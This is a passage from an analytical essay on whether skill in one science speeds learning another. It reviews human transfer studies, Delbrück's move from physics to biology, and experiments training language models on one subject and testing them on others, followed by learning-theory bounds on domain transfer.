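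Sala and colleagues' estimate of exactly zero partly reflects how they chose among corrected estimates. When a test found no clear evidence of an effect, they generally chose whichever was closest to zero. But even without the correction for publication bias, the average far transfer in studies with demanding control activities was only 0.04, so this choice made little difference.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the mind is like a muscle. Some of the memory training used exercises similar to the picture-matching task that activates the multiple-demand network. People did not get better at reasoning after this training, as they should have if using the network were enough to strengthen it.

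The results are weaker evidence about whether a chemist can learn geology. The programmes typically lasted weeks or months, whereas a scientific training takes years, and participants were tested immediately afterwards, so nobody measured how fast they could learn a new subject. Sala and colleagues infer that the lack of far transfer is an "invariant" of human cognition, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such short programmes. They also accept that analytic geometry helps with calculus, because the two overlap. Many pairs of sciences overlap too, so moving between them may be closer to near transfer.

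### What graduate students learn to do

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), studied training long enough to be a fair comparison. They tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. The second test included 77 students of law, 87 of medicine, 24 of psychology and 18 of chemistry.

Some questions required statistical reasoning. One asked why the leading baseball batter often averages .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever kept that up for a season. The best answer is that luck tends to even out over more games. Related questions dealt with misleading comparisons, such as a mayor crediting his police chief with a 12% fall in crime when crime in the two nearest similar cities has fallen by 18%.

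Other questions tested conditional reasoning, which uses rules of the form "if p, then q". For example, an airport official must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. Each passenger's form lists travel plans on one side and inoculations on the other, and the official can see only one side. He needs to turn over the forms of passengers who are entering and the forms that show no cholera inoculation. Many people forget the second check in abstract versions of this puzzle.

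After two years, the psychologists had improved a great deal at statistical reasoning, by 5.4 times the standard error of the measurement, and the medical students had improved by 3.1 times. Any gains by the lawyers and chemists were small enough to be chance. The lawyers, medical students and psychologists all improved at conditional reasoning, but the chemists did not. Practice on the test doesn't explain the gains, because other medical and law students who took it twice in about six weeks scored no higher the second time.

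With only 18 chemists, a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, this time comparing first-year students with third-year students. These are the percentages of correct answers, adjusted for differences in entrance scores:

| Students | Statistical reasoning, first year | Third year | Conditional reasoning, first year | Third year |
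|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5 | 64.2 | 32.7 | 51.6 |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4 | 36.1 | 53.3 | 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 31.3 |

There were only 17 natural-science psychologists across both years, so their decline may well be noise. The rise among the social-science psychologists is too large to dismiss as noise, and it agrees with the Michigan results.

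Lehman and colleagues explain the pattern by what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with small samples and tangled causes, and lawyers practise the logic of permissions and obligations. Early training in chemistry involves little of either. All the psychologists learn statistics, but those in the social-science branches get more practice applying it to everyday events, which may be why they improved more.

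Thorndike and Woodworth's principle allows more transfer than it first appears to, because an "identical element" can be abstract. The rule that small samples mislead applies both in a hospital and on a baseball field, and two years of using it in one can evidently help in the other. But chemistry students did not become better at reasoning in general. A psychologist who moved into epidemiology would already know about control groups, which a chemist would have to learn about almost from scratch.

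The study didn't test the chemists on geology, so it doesn't directly compare two sciences, but it fits well with the evidence for shared abilities. A first-year student who could become a good chemist could probably also become a good geologist, because both careers start from the same capacity to learn. Ten years later, the chemist knows many rules and remembers many cases, some of which apply to geology. The chemist still has the general capacity, but would need years to learn the rest of what a geologist knows.

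A few people excel in several fields, which Sala and colleagues attribute to superior cognitive ability that lets them learn everything faster. A study testing whether expertise in one field speeds learning in another would therefore have to compare experts with equally able beginners.

### A physicist moves into biology

Max Delbrück, who shared the 1969 Nobel Prize in medicine, shows what an expert can take from one science to another. He earned his doctorate in theoretical physics in 1930. Two years later he heard the physicist Niels Bohr lecture on light and life, and became interested in biology. In 1935, while working as a physicist in Berlin, he published a paper on mutation with a geneticist and a radiation physicist. He moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to study the genetics of fruit flies, but found the field's terminology and literature forbidding. He turned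 instead to viruses that infect bacteria. Emory Ellis, who was already growing such viruses there, taught him the laboratory methods.

In 1943 Delbrück and the microbiologist Salvador Luria published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to a virus. Contact with the virus might make a few bacteria resistant, or some might already be resistant through chance mutation. Luria grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If contact caused the resistance, every culture would have a similar number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the average. If mutations happened during growth, an early mutation would leave many resistant descendants, so a few cultures would have far more survivors than the rest. The counts varied enormously, as the mutation theory predicted.

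Delbrück supplied the mathematics. If each culture undergoes m mutations on average, the fraction of cultures with none is

p₀ = e⁻ᵐ

If 30% of the cultures have no survivors, the mean number of mutations per culture, m, is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Physicists use the same formula for the chance that no atom in a radioactive sample decays during a given interval. Delbrück also brought from physics a preference for the simplest system that shows the effect being studied, which is partly why he preferred viruses to flies.

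Delbrück had to learn genetics and how to grow bacteria and count viruses, and he depended on Luria, who had the idea for the experiment and did the bench work. Eleven years passed between Bohr's lecture and the paper. Physics also misled him in one respect. Following Bohr, he hoped that studying life would lead to a paradox like those of quantum mechanics and reveal new principles. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953, suggested instead that heredity depended on fairly ordinary chemistry.

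Delbrück's career can't establish how much physics helps with biology in general, because historians seldom write about physicists who moved into biology and achieved little. We also can't compare him with an equally clever person who started on viruses at the same time but knew no physics. His career does show that the help can be concentrated in a few powerful methods, while the physicist has to learn nearly everything else from the new field.

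### Individual minds or accumulated culture

The evidence so far concerns individual minds, but the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human achievement comes mainly from knowledge that communities build up over generations, often without anyone understanding why it works.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably, and one of their foods was nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The explorers made their own nardoo meal, apparently without some of the traditional steps, and grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Both men died. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but did not know how to prepare the fern safely.

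Chemists depend on inheritance in the same way. A student who learns the periodic table, buys purified reagents and reads about failed experiments is using the work of thousands of people. If this inheritance explains most of humans' ability to do every science, that ability is weaker evidence about individual minds. Bensinger's premise that evolution never selected brains for science would still be true, but the breadth would come largely from libraries, instruments and teachers. An expert who changed fields would then depend mostly on how much of the new field's knowledge was already written down and teachable.

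Defenders of individual intelligence can reply that other animals live among the same books and don't become scientists, even when they're brought up like human children. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua with their infant son. Later, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another, Viki, as their own child and spent years teaching her to speak, but she learned only about four words. Human culture isn't enough to make a chimpanzee a scientist, so something in the human brain must be necessary.

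This reply is correct, but it is compatible with Henrich's view that natural selection adapted human brains for learning from other people. A 2007 comparison supports his view. Two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about objects and quantities, but much better at learning from a demonstration. The crucial difference between the species could therefore be a talent for absorbing culture, including much of scientific reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether a trained scientist can reason well in a field where there is little to absorb.

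Delbrück's work on viruses is a partial test, because the field had few researchers and little settled theory when he entered it. Within two years he and Ellis published a method for measuring how the viruses multiply that became standard. Individual ability clearly mattered, since others had access to the same journals. But the technique for counting viruses came from bacteriologists and the mathematics from physicists, so even in a young science he worked mostly with other people's inventions.

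## Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another

The most direct test of the shared-skill claim is to copy a base language model, train each copy on a different subject and give every copy the same tests. Researchers can't make this comparison with a single human student. Models in these experiments often improved in subjects other than the one they were trained on. It is hard to tell whether they learned something that carried over or only got better at using material from their earlier training.

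### Which subjects gain from training on others

Cheng and colleagues compared six kinds of problem: mathematics, code, science, logic (including grid puzzles and rule-finding tasks), simulation (predicting what a short program will output) and tabular (answering questions about tables of figures). They used reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems of each kind to train separate copies of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen is a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 7B means seven billion internal numbers.

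Training on other subjects noticeably raised scores in mathematics, code and science, while scores in logic, simulation and tabular problems rose mainly after training on problems of the same kind. Both sizes of model showed much the same pattern. Copies trained on all six subjects did about as well on each as copies trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. This supports the shared-learner claim, since one network learned six kinds of problem with little interference.

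Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on any subject can draw out this knowledge, whereas the model has to learn the less familiar puzzles more or less from scratch. If so, the gains in mathematics come mostly from eliciting what the model already knew. Their results on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, fit this explanation, since the 7B base model caught up with a version trained on all six subjects once each had 64 attempts per problem. This explanation weakens the shared-skill claim, because it means that training on other subjects helped most where the model had least to learn.

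But the researchers did not measure how much of each subject Qwen2.5 had read, and differences in test difficulty could explain some of the pattern. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects readily raised scores on the easier tests but raised scores on the harder ones much less. Suppose training in one subject raises the chance of getting each reasoning step right from 80% to 85%. The score on three-step problems then rises from 51% to 61%. With the same improvement in skill, the score on 20-step problems rises only from about 1% to 4%, which is easy to miss.

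The format of a model's answers can also affect its score. Cheng and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, another group's model, which started from the same 32B base and trained mainly on mathematics. It scored 55.7% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while their own model trained on all six subjects scored 50.6%. On grid puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and their model scored 45.2%. The puzzle score may understate how well Open-Reasoner-Zero's reasoning carried over to logic. The test gives partial credit for a partly correct grid, so a score this close to zero suggests that the marking program could not parse most of the answers.

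Even within one subject, the choice of training problems affects how well a model performs in other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its AIME score was 5.9 points higher, but its score on simple programming tasks was 9.2 points lower. Measured transfer from mathematics to code therefore depends on which mathematics problems are used for training and which programming tasks are used for testing.

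Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base and published a score for every pair of subjects. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of four subjects (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), using 5,000 problems per subject. In every logic problem, the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. The puzzles come in 36 other types. They tested the copies on MATH-500, GPQA and unseen problems from the logic and puzzle sets.

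The table's 4B rows show their results. The 14B rows come from Huan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using two methods.

| Model and training method | Trained on | Tested on | Change in score (points) | Change after training on the tested subject (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Science | Mathematics | +20.8 | +25.7 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Logic | Mathematics | +24.2 | +25.7 |
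| 4B, reinforcement learning | Puzzles | Mathematics | +18.2 | +25.7 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Science | +9.0 | +27.3 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Logic | Science | +13.4 | +27.3 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Puzzles | Science | +18.5 | +27.3 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Logic | +9.0 | +76.6 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Science | Logic | +3.6 | +76.6 |
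| 4B, reinforcement learning | Puzzles | Logic | +12.8 | +76.6 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Puzzles | +3.8 | +26.7 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Science | Puzzles | +2.3 | +26.7 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | Logic | Puzzles | +3.4 | +26.7 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Science | +15.1 | – |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Code | +10.9 | – |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Medicine | +2.6 | – |
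| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | Mathematics | Science | +13.3 | – |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | Mathematics | Code | −7.8 | – |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | Mathematics | Medicine | −2.8 | – |

In the 4B model, training on knights and knaves improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, a transfer ratio of 24.2/25.7, or 0.94. The ratio from mathematics to knights and knaves was only 0.12. Like Cheng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is that pretraining covered mathematics well, science less well and the logic and puzzle problems hardly at all.

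The science results are stranger, because among the other subjects mathematics helped least and miscellaneous puzzles helped most, although a physics question has far more in common with mathematics than with a puzzle. The explanation may lie in how readable the model's answers were. It scored about 10% before training, probably because many of its answers were unreadable. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, and training on logic raised it to 21.5%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so these two gains may reflect only more readable answers. Only the copies trained on puzzles (29.2%) and on science (36.9%) scored above the guessing rate.

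Small score differences in this study mean little. The four copies began as the same model, yet their first recorded mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The copy trained on mathematics scored 66.3% in the training records and 82.8% in a later comparison, presumably under different test settings, and that gap is nearly as large as some of the transfer effects.

### Learning a second subject after a first

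Yang and colleagues also trained their model on one subject and then on a second, and compared its final score in the second subject with that of a copy trained on the second alone. If learning one subject prepares a model for the next, the copies trained on both should score higher.

Learning another subject first raised the final score in five of the 12 ordered pairs and lowered it in seven, with an average change of −1.2 points. The largest gain was 2.5 points, for science after mathematics. Learning science first lowered the final mathematics score by 5.0 points and the final logic score by 7.6. The experiment measured final scores and not how quickly the model reached them, so it doesn't fully test the faster-learning claim, but the results give that claim little support.

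Training on a second subject could also lower a model's score on the first. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. Further training on logic or puzzles instead lowered its score by only 0.8 points. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave final scores of 84.0% in mathematics, 36.7% in science and 87.3% in logic. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8%. Yang and colleagues don't know why the order matters so much, and they report no margins of error to show how much the scores might vary if the experiments were repeated.

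Training on the three subjects together avoided most of the damage, with scores of 80.4%, 40.0% and 95.4%. The logic score was seven points higher than after training on logic alone. The other subjects may have helped, though the mixed model also trained on more problems in total. Developers have reason to train a model on the sciences together if possible, because a model that learns them in sequence may forget the first.

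### Rewarding answers and imitating solutions

Forgetting also depends on how the model learns. Huan and colleagues used the same mathematics problems for both methods. For supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the 14B model was trained to imitate those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the 14B model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

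Both methods raised mathematics scores. The average over four tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with reinforcement learning and to 49.8% with imitation of solutions that included extended reasoning. Both models also improved on average on four other reasoning tests, covering science, code, medicine and planning, but much of that improvement came from the planning test that had inflated one model's Transferability Index. The average of the other three tests rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5% with imitation.

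On four tests that need little reasoning, the imitating model's average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the other model's rose to 53.2%. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. On a test of recognising made-up statements, it fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, so low that the model may have stopped answering in the expected form. Huan and colleagues had seen a similar contrast among more than 20 published models, where those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better. The controlled comparison is better evidence, because the published models also differed in their data and in many other ways.

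The same problems may have had such different side effects because the two training methods change a model in different ways. Imitation pushes the model towards every word of a solution that another model wrote, including words that have nothing to do with why the solution works. Reinforcement learning strengthens text that the model already tends to produce. Huan and colleagues looked at which words had changed most in probability. In the reinforcement-learning model, these were notably connecting words such as "But" and "So", while in the imitating model many were irrelevant to the task. Writing "But" more readily may help a model reconsider a doubtful step, which would be useful in chemistry as well as in algebra.

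These experiments are some of the better evidence for a shared skill, although the skill may be a habit that the base model already had. In one result that strongly suggests this, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's score on a test of questions about a conversation from 10.0% to 28.2%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model to read conversations, so it had probably become better at delivering answers.

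### When random rewards work too

The strongest objection to all these results comes from *Checking the Checkers*, where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score 74% as much as correct rewards did. A different Qwen model gained between 71% and 94% as much in mathematics from training on science, logic or puzzles as from training on mathematics. If random rewards can produce nearly the same gains, we may learn very little from those figures about what science and mathematics have in common.

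Researchers have proposed three explanations for the effect. The first is that "clipping" combined with random rewards may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which suits mathematics. The second is that the model had memorised the test. It could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening part, whereas Meta's Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. The third is that a strong model makes few mistakes, so random rewards seldom reinforce a bad answer.

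The effect largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. The starting score of the Qwen mathematics models also depends heavily on the prompt's wording and format, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), so a large gain may partly reflect an unsuitable starting prompt. These results could suggest that the problem is specific to Qwen and to old tests.

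Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give reason to think it is wider than that. They tested OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. In one experiment they replaced every training question with a string of random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and gave rewards at random. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the researchers removed the instruction as well, its score never rose above 23%.

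The best run overstates the typical gain from random rewards. In another of their experiments, a model that began at 13.5% reached 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Results from random rewards vary widely between runs, whereas training on logic, science and puzzles all gave Yang and colleagues' model large gains in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers in another subject is evidently more reliable than rewarding answers at random. It may simply be a more reliable way to draw out the same dormant ability, since an answer is more likely to be right if the model works through the problem and states its conclusion clearly.

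Mao and colleagues also compared snapshots of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Correct rewards barely helped snapshots from early in pretraining but worked on later ones. Random rewards produced large gains only in snapshots taken after midtraining had begun. Two snapshots both started at 3.5% accuracy, but their best runs with the same correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%. So a base model's score doesn't show how much dormant ability it has. An experiment on transfer from chemistry to geology could succeed with one model and fail with another that started with the same geology score.

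Despite this objection, there is evidence that reinforcement learning can produce real learning within one subject. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards on freshly generated calculations raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the best it could reach in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards brought only slight, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. To show that learning transfers between subjects, a study would need to train a second copy of the model on the same problems with random rewards, and count only the gain beyond that copy's as transfer. The main comparisons by Cheng, Yang and Huan and their colleagues include no such copy, so mathematics, the subject with the largest gains, provides the weakest evidence for shared skill.

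### Training on several sciences together

All of these experiments treat "science" as a single subject. A higher science score after training on logic does not show whether learning chemistry helps a model with geology, and neither does a higher score after training on science, because the training data mixes the two. Researchers who do distinguish between sciences usually want to build a better model, and their comparisons seldom isolate transfer from one science to another.

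*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) combines 1.25 million training examples from seven scientific disciplines. According to *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026), models trained on this mixture outperformed the corresponding ready-made models, and larger models benefited most. This is good support for the shared-learner claim, but it doesn't isolate transfer, because a better chemistry score may come entirely from the chemistry examples in the mixture. Measuring transfer would require leaving chemistry out of the training data and seeing how much of the improvement remained.

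Bouras's own experiment comes closer. He used a language model to extract 1,389 chains of reasoning from research papers, each leading from prior knowledge to a new hypothesis in three to six steps. About 37% came from biomedicine, 44% from AI research and the rest from papers that combine computing with biology or medicine. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these chains, on a similar collection from computer science, or on an equal mix of the two, using 1,180 examples each time. A program then scored how closely the model's hypotheses matched the real ones in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

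The model trained on half of each collection scored 0.668 on Bouras's test, compared with 0.673 for the specialist. On the computer science test it scored 0.767, compared with 0.769. Bouras concludes that examples from the other field made up for the missing half, and that scientific reasoning is largely the same across fields. But the remaining 590 examples may have been enough to learn the task on their own. Bouras doesn't report a model trained on only those 590, which would test this.

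The two fields also overlap, since Bouras's collection contains hundreds of AI papers and the computer science collection comes from AI conferences. The near-tie holds only for the hypotheses. When the models had to state the core insight in a few words, the mixed model scored 0.549 on the computer science test and the specialist scored 0.609. Before fine-tuning, the model never produced the required structure, so part of every gain came from learning the format.

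Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, compared specialists with a generalist on a larger scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, code, science, the use of software tools, and safety judgments. The five specialists averaged 55.5% on tests in their own fields, while the generalist, trained by the same standard method on all five fields, averaged 52.7%. Each specialist received as much training in its one field as the generalist received across all five, so the generalist's lower score does not necessarily mean that the subjects interfered with each other.

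The generalist did surprisingly well in science, scoring 43.1% to the science specialist's 43.7%. Both models started from about 35.3% and trained on the same 4,000 science problems, but the generalist got 93% of the specialist's gain with roughly a fifth as much practice on them. The other subjects may have helped, or the specialist may have learned all it could from those problems long before its training ended. Testing the specialist after a fifth of its training would show which explanation is right.

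Yu and colleagues then designed a method to make use of any help subjects give each other. It divides each solution into passages and estimates whether an adjustment that improves one passage would also improve another. It then brings helpful pairs together and keeps harmful pairs apart. With this method the single model averaged 56.6%, slightly above the five specialists. When the researchers scrambled the estimates so that the method paired passages wrongly, the average fell to 49.7%. Subjects evidently help and hinder each other in ways a training method can detect, but this result doesn't identify which subject helped which.

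To illustrate help from mathematics to science, Yu and colleagues present two problems from SciBench, a collection of college-level science problems. The first concerns a muscle fibre that behaves like a spring with a force constant k of 750 newtons per metre. It contracts by x = 3.5 centimetres and lifts a weight, and the question is how much work it does:

W = ½kx² = ½ × 750 × 0.035² ≈ 0.46 joules

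The model trained by the standard method set up the same integral but answered −0.46, because it kept the minus sign from the law for a spring's restoring force. The model trained by the new method reasoned that a muscle lifting a weight does positive work, and got the answer right.

In the second problem, a quantum particle has a potential energy made up of fourth powers of its coordinates and a total energy E of 10 electronvolts. The task is to find the average potential energy. The virial theorem relates average kinetic energy T to average potential energy V. For fourth powers it gives 2T = 4V, so T = 2V and E = T + V = 3V. The answer is 10/3, or about 3.33 electronvolts. The standard model correctly stated that the two energies add up to 10 but concluded that there was too little information to go further, while the other model used the theorem.

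These are weak examples of mathematics helping science. Both models had trained on both subjects, and the researchers selected the cases. More importantly, the mathematics was hardly the obstacle. If anything, the two cases show how much solving a science problem depends on knowing the science. In the first, the standard model had the right integral but did not correctly interpret what the minus sign meant for a muscle. In the second, it lacked a theorem of physics, and the algebra that follows from that theorem takes one line.

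### When the teacher matters more than the subject

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the two models differed in whose text they learned from as well as in how they learned. Another training method separates these factors. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt and a teacher model judges every token of it. The training signal for a token is

A = ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for the token)

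If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, A is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives the word a lower probability than the student does, A is negative and training makes the word less likely. The teacher only has to supply these probabilities, so it doesn't need to solve the problem.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used this method with small students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (internal numbers). With some teachers, students that practised only on code or science questions improved at mathematics almost to the teacher's level. Practice on mathematics questions also improved their programming. Further experiments show that much of this apparently strong transfer between subjects came from the teacher.

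One teacher, a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, was worse at science than its student. Training with this teacher lowered the student's science score, whether the practice questions were about science or mathematics. In both cases, the student became more like its teacher.

The breadth of learning also depended on the teacher's base model. A student learned broadly if its teacher was a further-trained version of the student's own base model. If the teacher came from a different base model, the student learned mainly the subject it practised, even when that teacher was the stronger model. In one experiment, a 7B student had an unrelated teacher for mathematics and a related one for science and instruction-following. Giving the student a larger share of mathematics questions made it worse at mathematics, because the related teacher was very good at mathematics and the extra questions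 reduced the share of training from that teacher.

Li and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the practice problems. Problems that the teacher model failed in all four attempts were as useful as those it solved every time. Even primary-school arithmetic produced over 80% of the usual improvement on competition mathematics. Since the student models could not have been learning the answers, they were learning a way of working.

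These results support one part of the transfer argument. The students could acquire what further training had changed in the related teachers from questions in mathematics, code or science, so the change must have affected how the teachers handled all three. One would expect this if the subjects share some machinery. But the teacher already had the ability in mathematics, so a student's acquiring it while answering chemistry questions is not evidence that chemistry itself can produce it. When a stronger model supplies the solutions or the marks in an experiment, it is easy to mistake the teacher's influence for the subject's.

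### From small models to the largest

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and researchers usually trained them on a few thousand to some tens of thousands of problems. Experiments of this size are enough to show that transfer can be positive or negative, that it can differ depending on which subject the model learns first, and that a training method can worsen performance on subjects outside the training data. A counterexample in a small model is enough to refute the idea that better reasoning in one subject always improves the rest.

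Nearly all the cross-subject results come from Qwen models. Even Li and colleagues' student models, which learned from the output of a larger system, were largely Qwen, so they share much of whatever was special about Qwen's pretraining. Llama responded differently to random rewards, and in *Reasoning or Memorization?* correct rewards did not lift a Llama model above its own best-of-16 score on new calculations. A ratio of 0.94 from logic to mathematics in one 4B model is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in a system from another developer.

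Scale can change the result within a model family too. Cheng and colleagues found the same broad pattern of transfer at 7B and 32B. But on AIME, the larger model, trained on all six subjects, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts the two were given, whereas the smaller one lost its lead at 64 attempts. Larger models may learn new skills from training that only brings out existing skills in smaller ones. They may also show less transfer on these tests if their scores are already near the maximum.

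The tests use short questions with answers that a program can check. A model can improve on hundreds of these without getting better at choosing an experiment or working out why one failed, and Bensinger's argument depends most on that general judgement. Developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, also have little reason to train on one science and leave out the others. A frontier model that practises chemistry has already had extensive training in geology, so the effect on its geology score could be very different from any effect seen in a 4B model that began below the guessing rate.

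## When theory predicts that one field will help with another

The results of training experiments vary by subject and model, and we can't predict from them what will happen with an untested pair of sciences. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much data a learner needs, can at least provide the conditions under which one field should help with another.

### Why no learner is best at everything

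The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, seems to rule out a general scientist. It shows that every learner scores 50% on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. For example, suppose a learner has to sort four rock samples into types A and B. It has seen the labels of two samples and must guess the other two, which could be AA, AB, BA or BB. If all four possibilities are equally likely, any guess gets one of the two right on average, whatever the learner inferred from the samples it saw.

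But nearly all possible problems are random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. The chance that a random string can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so at most about one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits. Scientific data are much more compressible. For example, Kepler's three short laws reproduce long tables of planetary positions.

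Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks learned the data even though the tables had no spatial structure, and a mathematical guarantee based on simplicity accounted for most of their success. Even language models with random, untrained weights were more likely to generate simple sequences. This supports the shared-learner claim, because a learner biased toward simple rules can do well in many subjects.

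Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he averaged over all problems to prove theorems, not to describe the world. He cautions, however, that showing real problems are not random doesn't justify any particular learner, because performance depends on how well the learner's assumptions fit the problems it meets. He imagines two scientists with the same set of methods, one who always picks the method that did best on held-out data and one who always picks the worst. Over all possible problems, the second wins as often as the first. Nearly everyone would still choose the first, which requires an assumption about what the world is like. The transfer argument rests on the same kind of assumption, and the theorem doesn't count against it.

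Simplicity doesn't make one science useful for another, though, since two subjects could each follow short rules that have nothing in common. What matters is how much of the new science's rules the old one already supplies. A bound that Goldblum and colleagues use can put a number on this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the learned rule's description in bits and n is the number of examples. Suppose a rule for classifying rocks takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 19 percentage points above the training error. If chemistry already supplies 600 of the bits, a chemistry expert needs only the other 400, and about 4,000 examples give the same guarantee. That is a 60% saving in data, which is what the faster-learning claim predicts. The 600 bits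 are invented, and nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the calculation gives "shared machinery" a definite meaning.

### Using one rule in two sciences

A demanding form of transfer is to take a rule learned in one science and apply it unchanged in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied problems like this, such as moving a spam filter from one group of email users to another. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

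error on target ≤ error on source + ½ × distance between domains + λ

Suppose the source field is chemistry, the target field is geology, and the task is to decide from an infrared spectrum whether a sample contains carbonate.

- The error on the source is how often the learned rule is wrong about laboratory powders, say 5%.
- The distance measures how differently the candidate rules can behave on the two kinds of sample. Rocks are mixtures with weathered surfaces, so their spectra are messier. Let half the distance be 10%.
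- λ is the error of the best single rule for both domains, adding its error rate on powders to its error rate on rocks. Carbonate absorbs at similar wavelengths in a flask and in a cliff, so λ might be only 4%.

The rule's error on rocks is then at most 19%. The proof compares the learned rule with the best joint rule. On rocks, the learned rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. On powders, they disagree no more often than their two error rates added together, and the distance limits how much more often they can disagree on rocks. The bound is the joint rule's error on rocks plus this limit on how often the two rules disagree there.

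Researchers can estimate the distance without knowing any of the right answers in geology. They train a classifier to tell the two domains apart, choosing from a family in which each classifier marks the cases where some pair of candidate rules disagrees. The distance ranges from 0, if the best classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, if it is always right. An error rate of 45% on each domain gives a distance of 2 × (1 − (0.45 + 0.45)) = 0.2, and half of that is the 10% above.

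For other tasks λ can be large. Suppose the learner has to decide whether a chemical reaction is too slow to matter. An organic chemist can ignore a reaction that takes a thousand years, but a geologist can't. If the learner sees only the reaction's speed, the two sciences require opposite answers to the same input, so no single rule does well in both, and more practice in chemistry won't help.

This problem goes away if the learner is also told how much time the reaction has, because comparing the two times works in both sciences. Whether two sciences share a rule therefore depends partly on how their problems are described. But this information also makes the domains easy to tell apart, since laboratory reactions have hours and geological ones have millions of years. With a flexible enough set of candidate rules, the distance reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error of 100%.

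This is a serious limitation for language models. They can easily tell a chemistry question from a geology question, so the bound predicts neither success nor failure. A model that had learned to compare the two times would still do well in geology.

Ben-David and colleagues also consider a learner that has a little data from the target field. It minimises a weighted error, with weight α on geology and 1 − α on chemistry. This weighted error differs from the geology error by at most (1 − α)(½ × distance + λ), which is 7 percentage points in the carbonate example if α is 0.5. When geology examples are scarce, the chemistry data can be worth using despite this difference. As geology examples accumulate, the learner should rely on them more. With the best choice of α, the guarantee is never worse than the one from geology data alone, which supports a modest version of the faster-learning claim.

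### Shared features and a small final part

A chemist who takes up geology keeps the useful concepts and learns how geologists use them, rather than applying chemical rules unchanged. Theorists model this with a shared representation (a set of features computed from the raw input) and a small final part that differs for each task.

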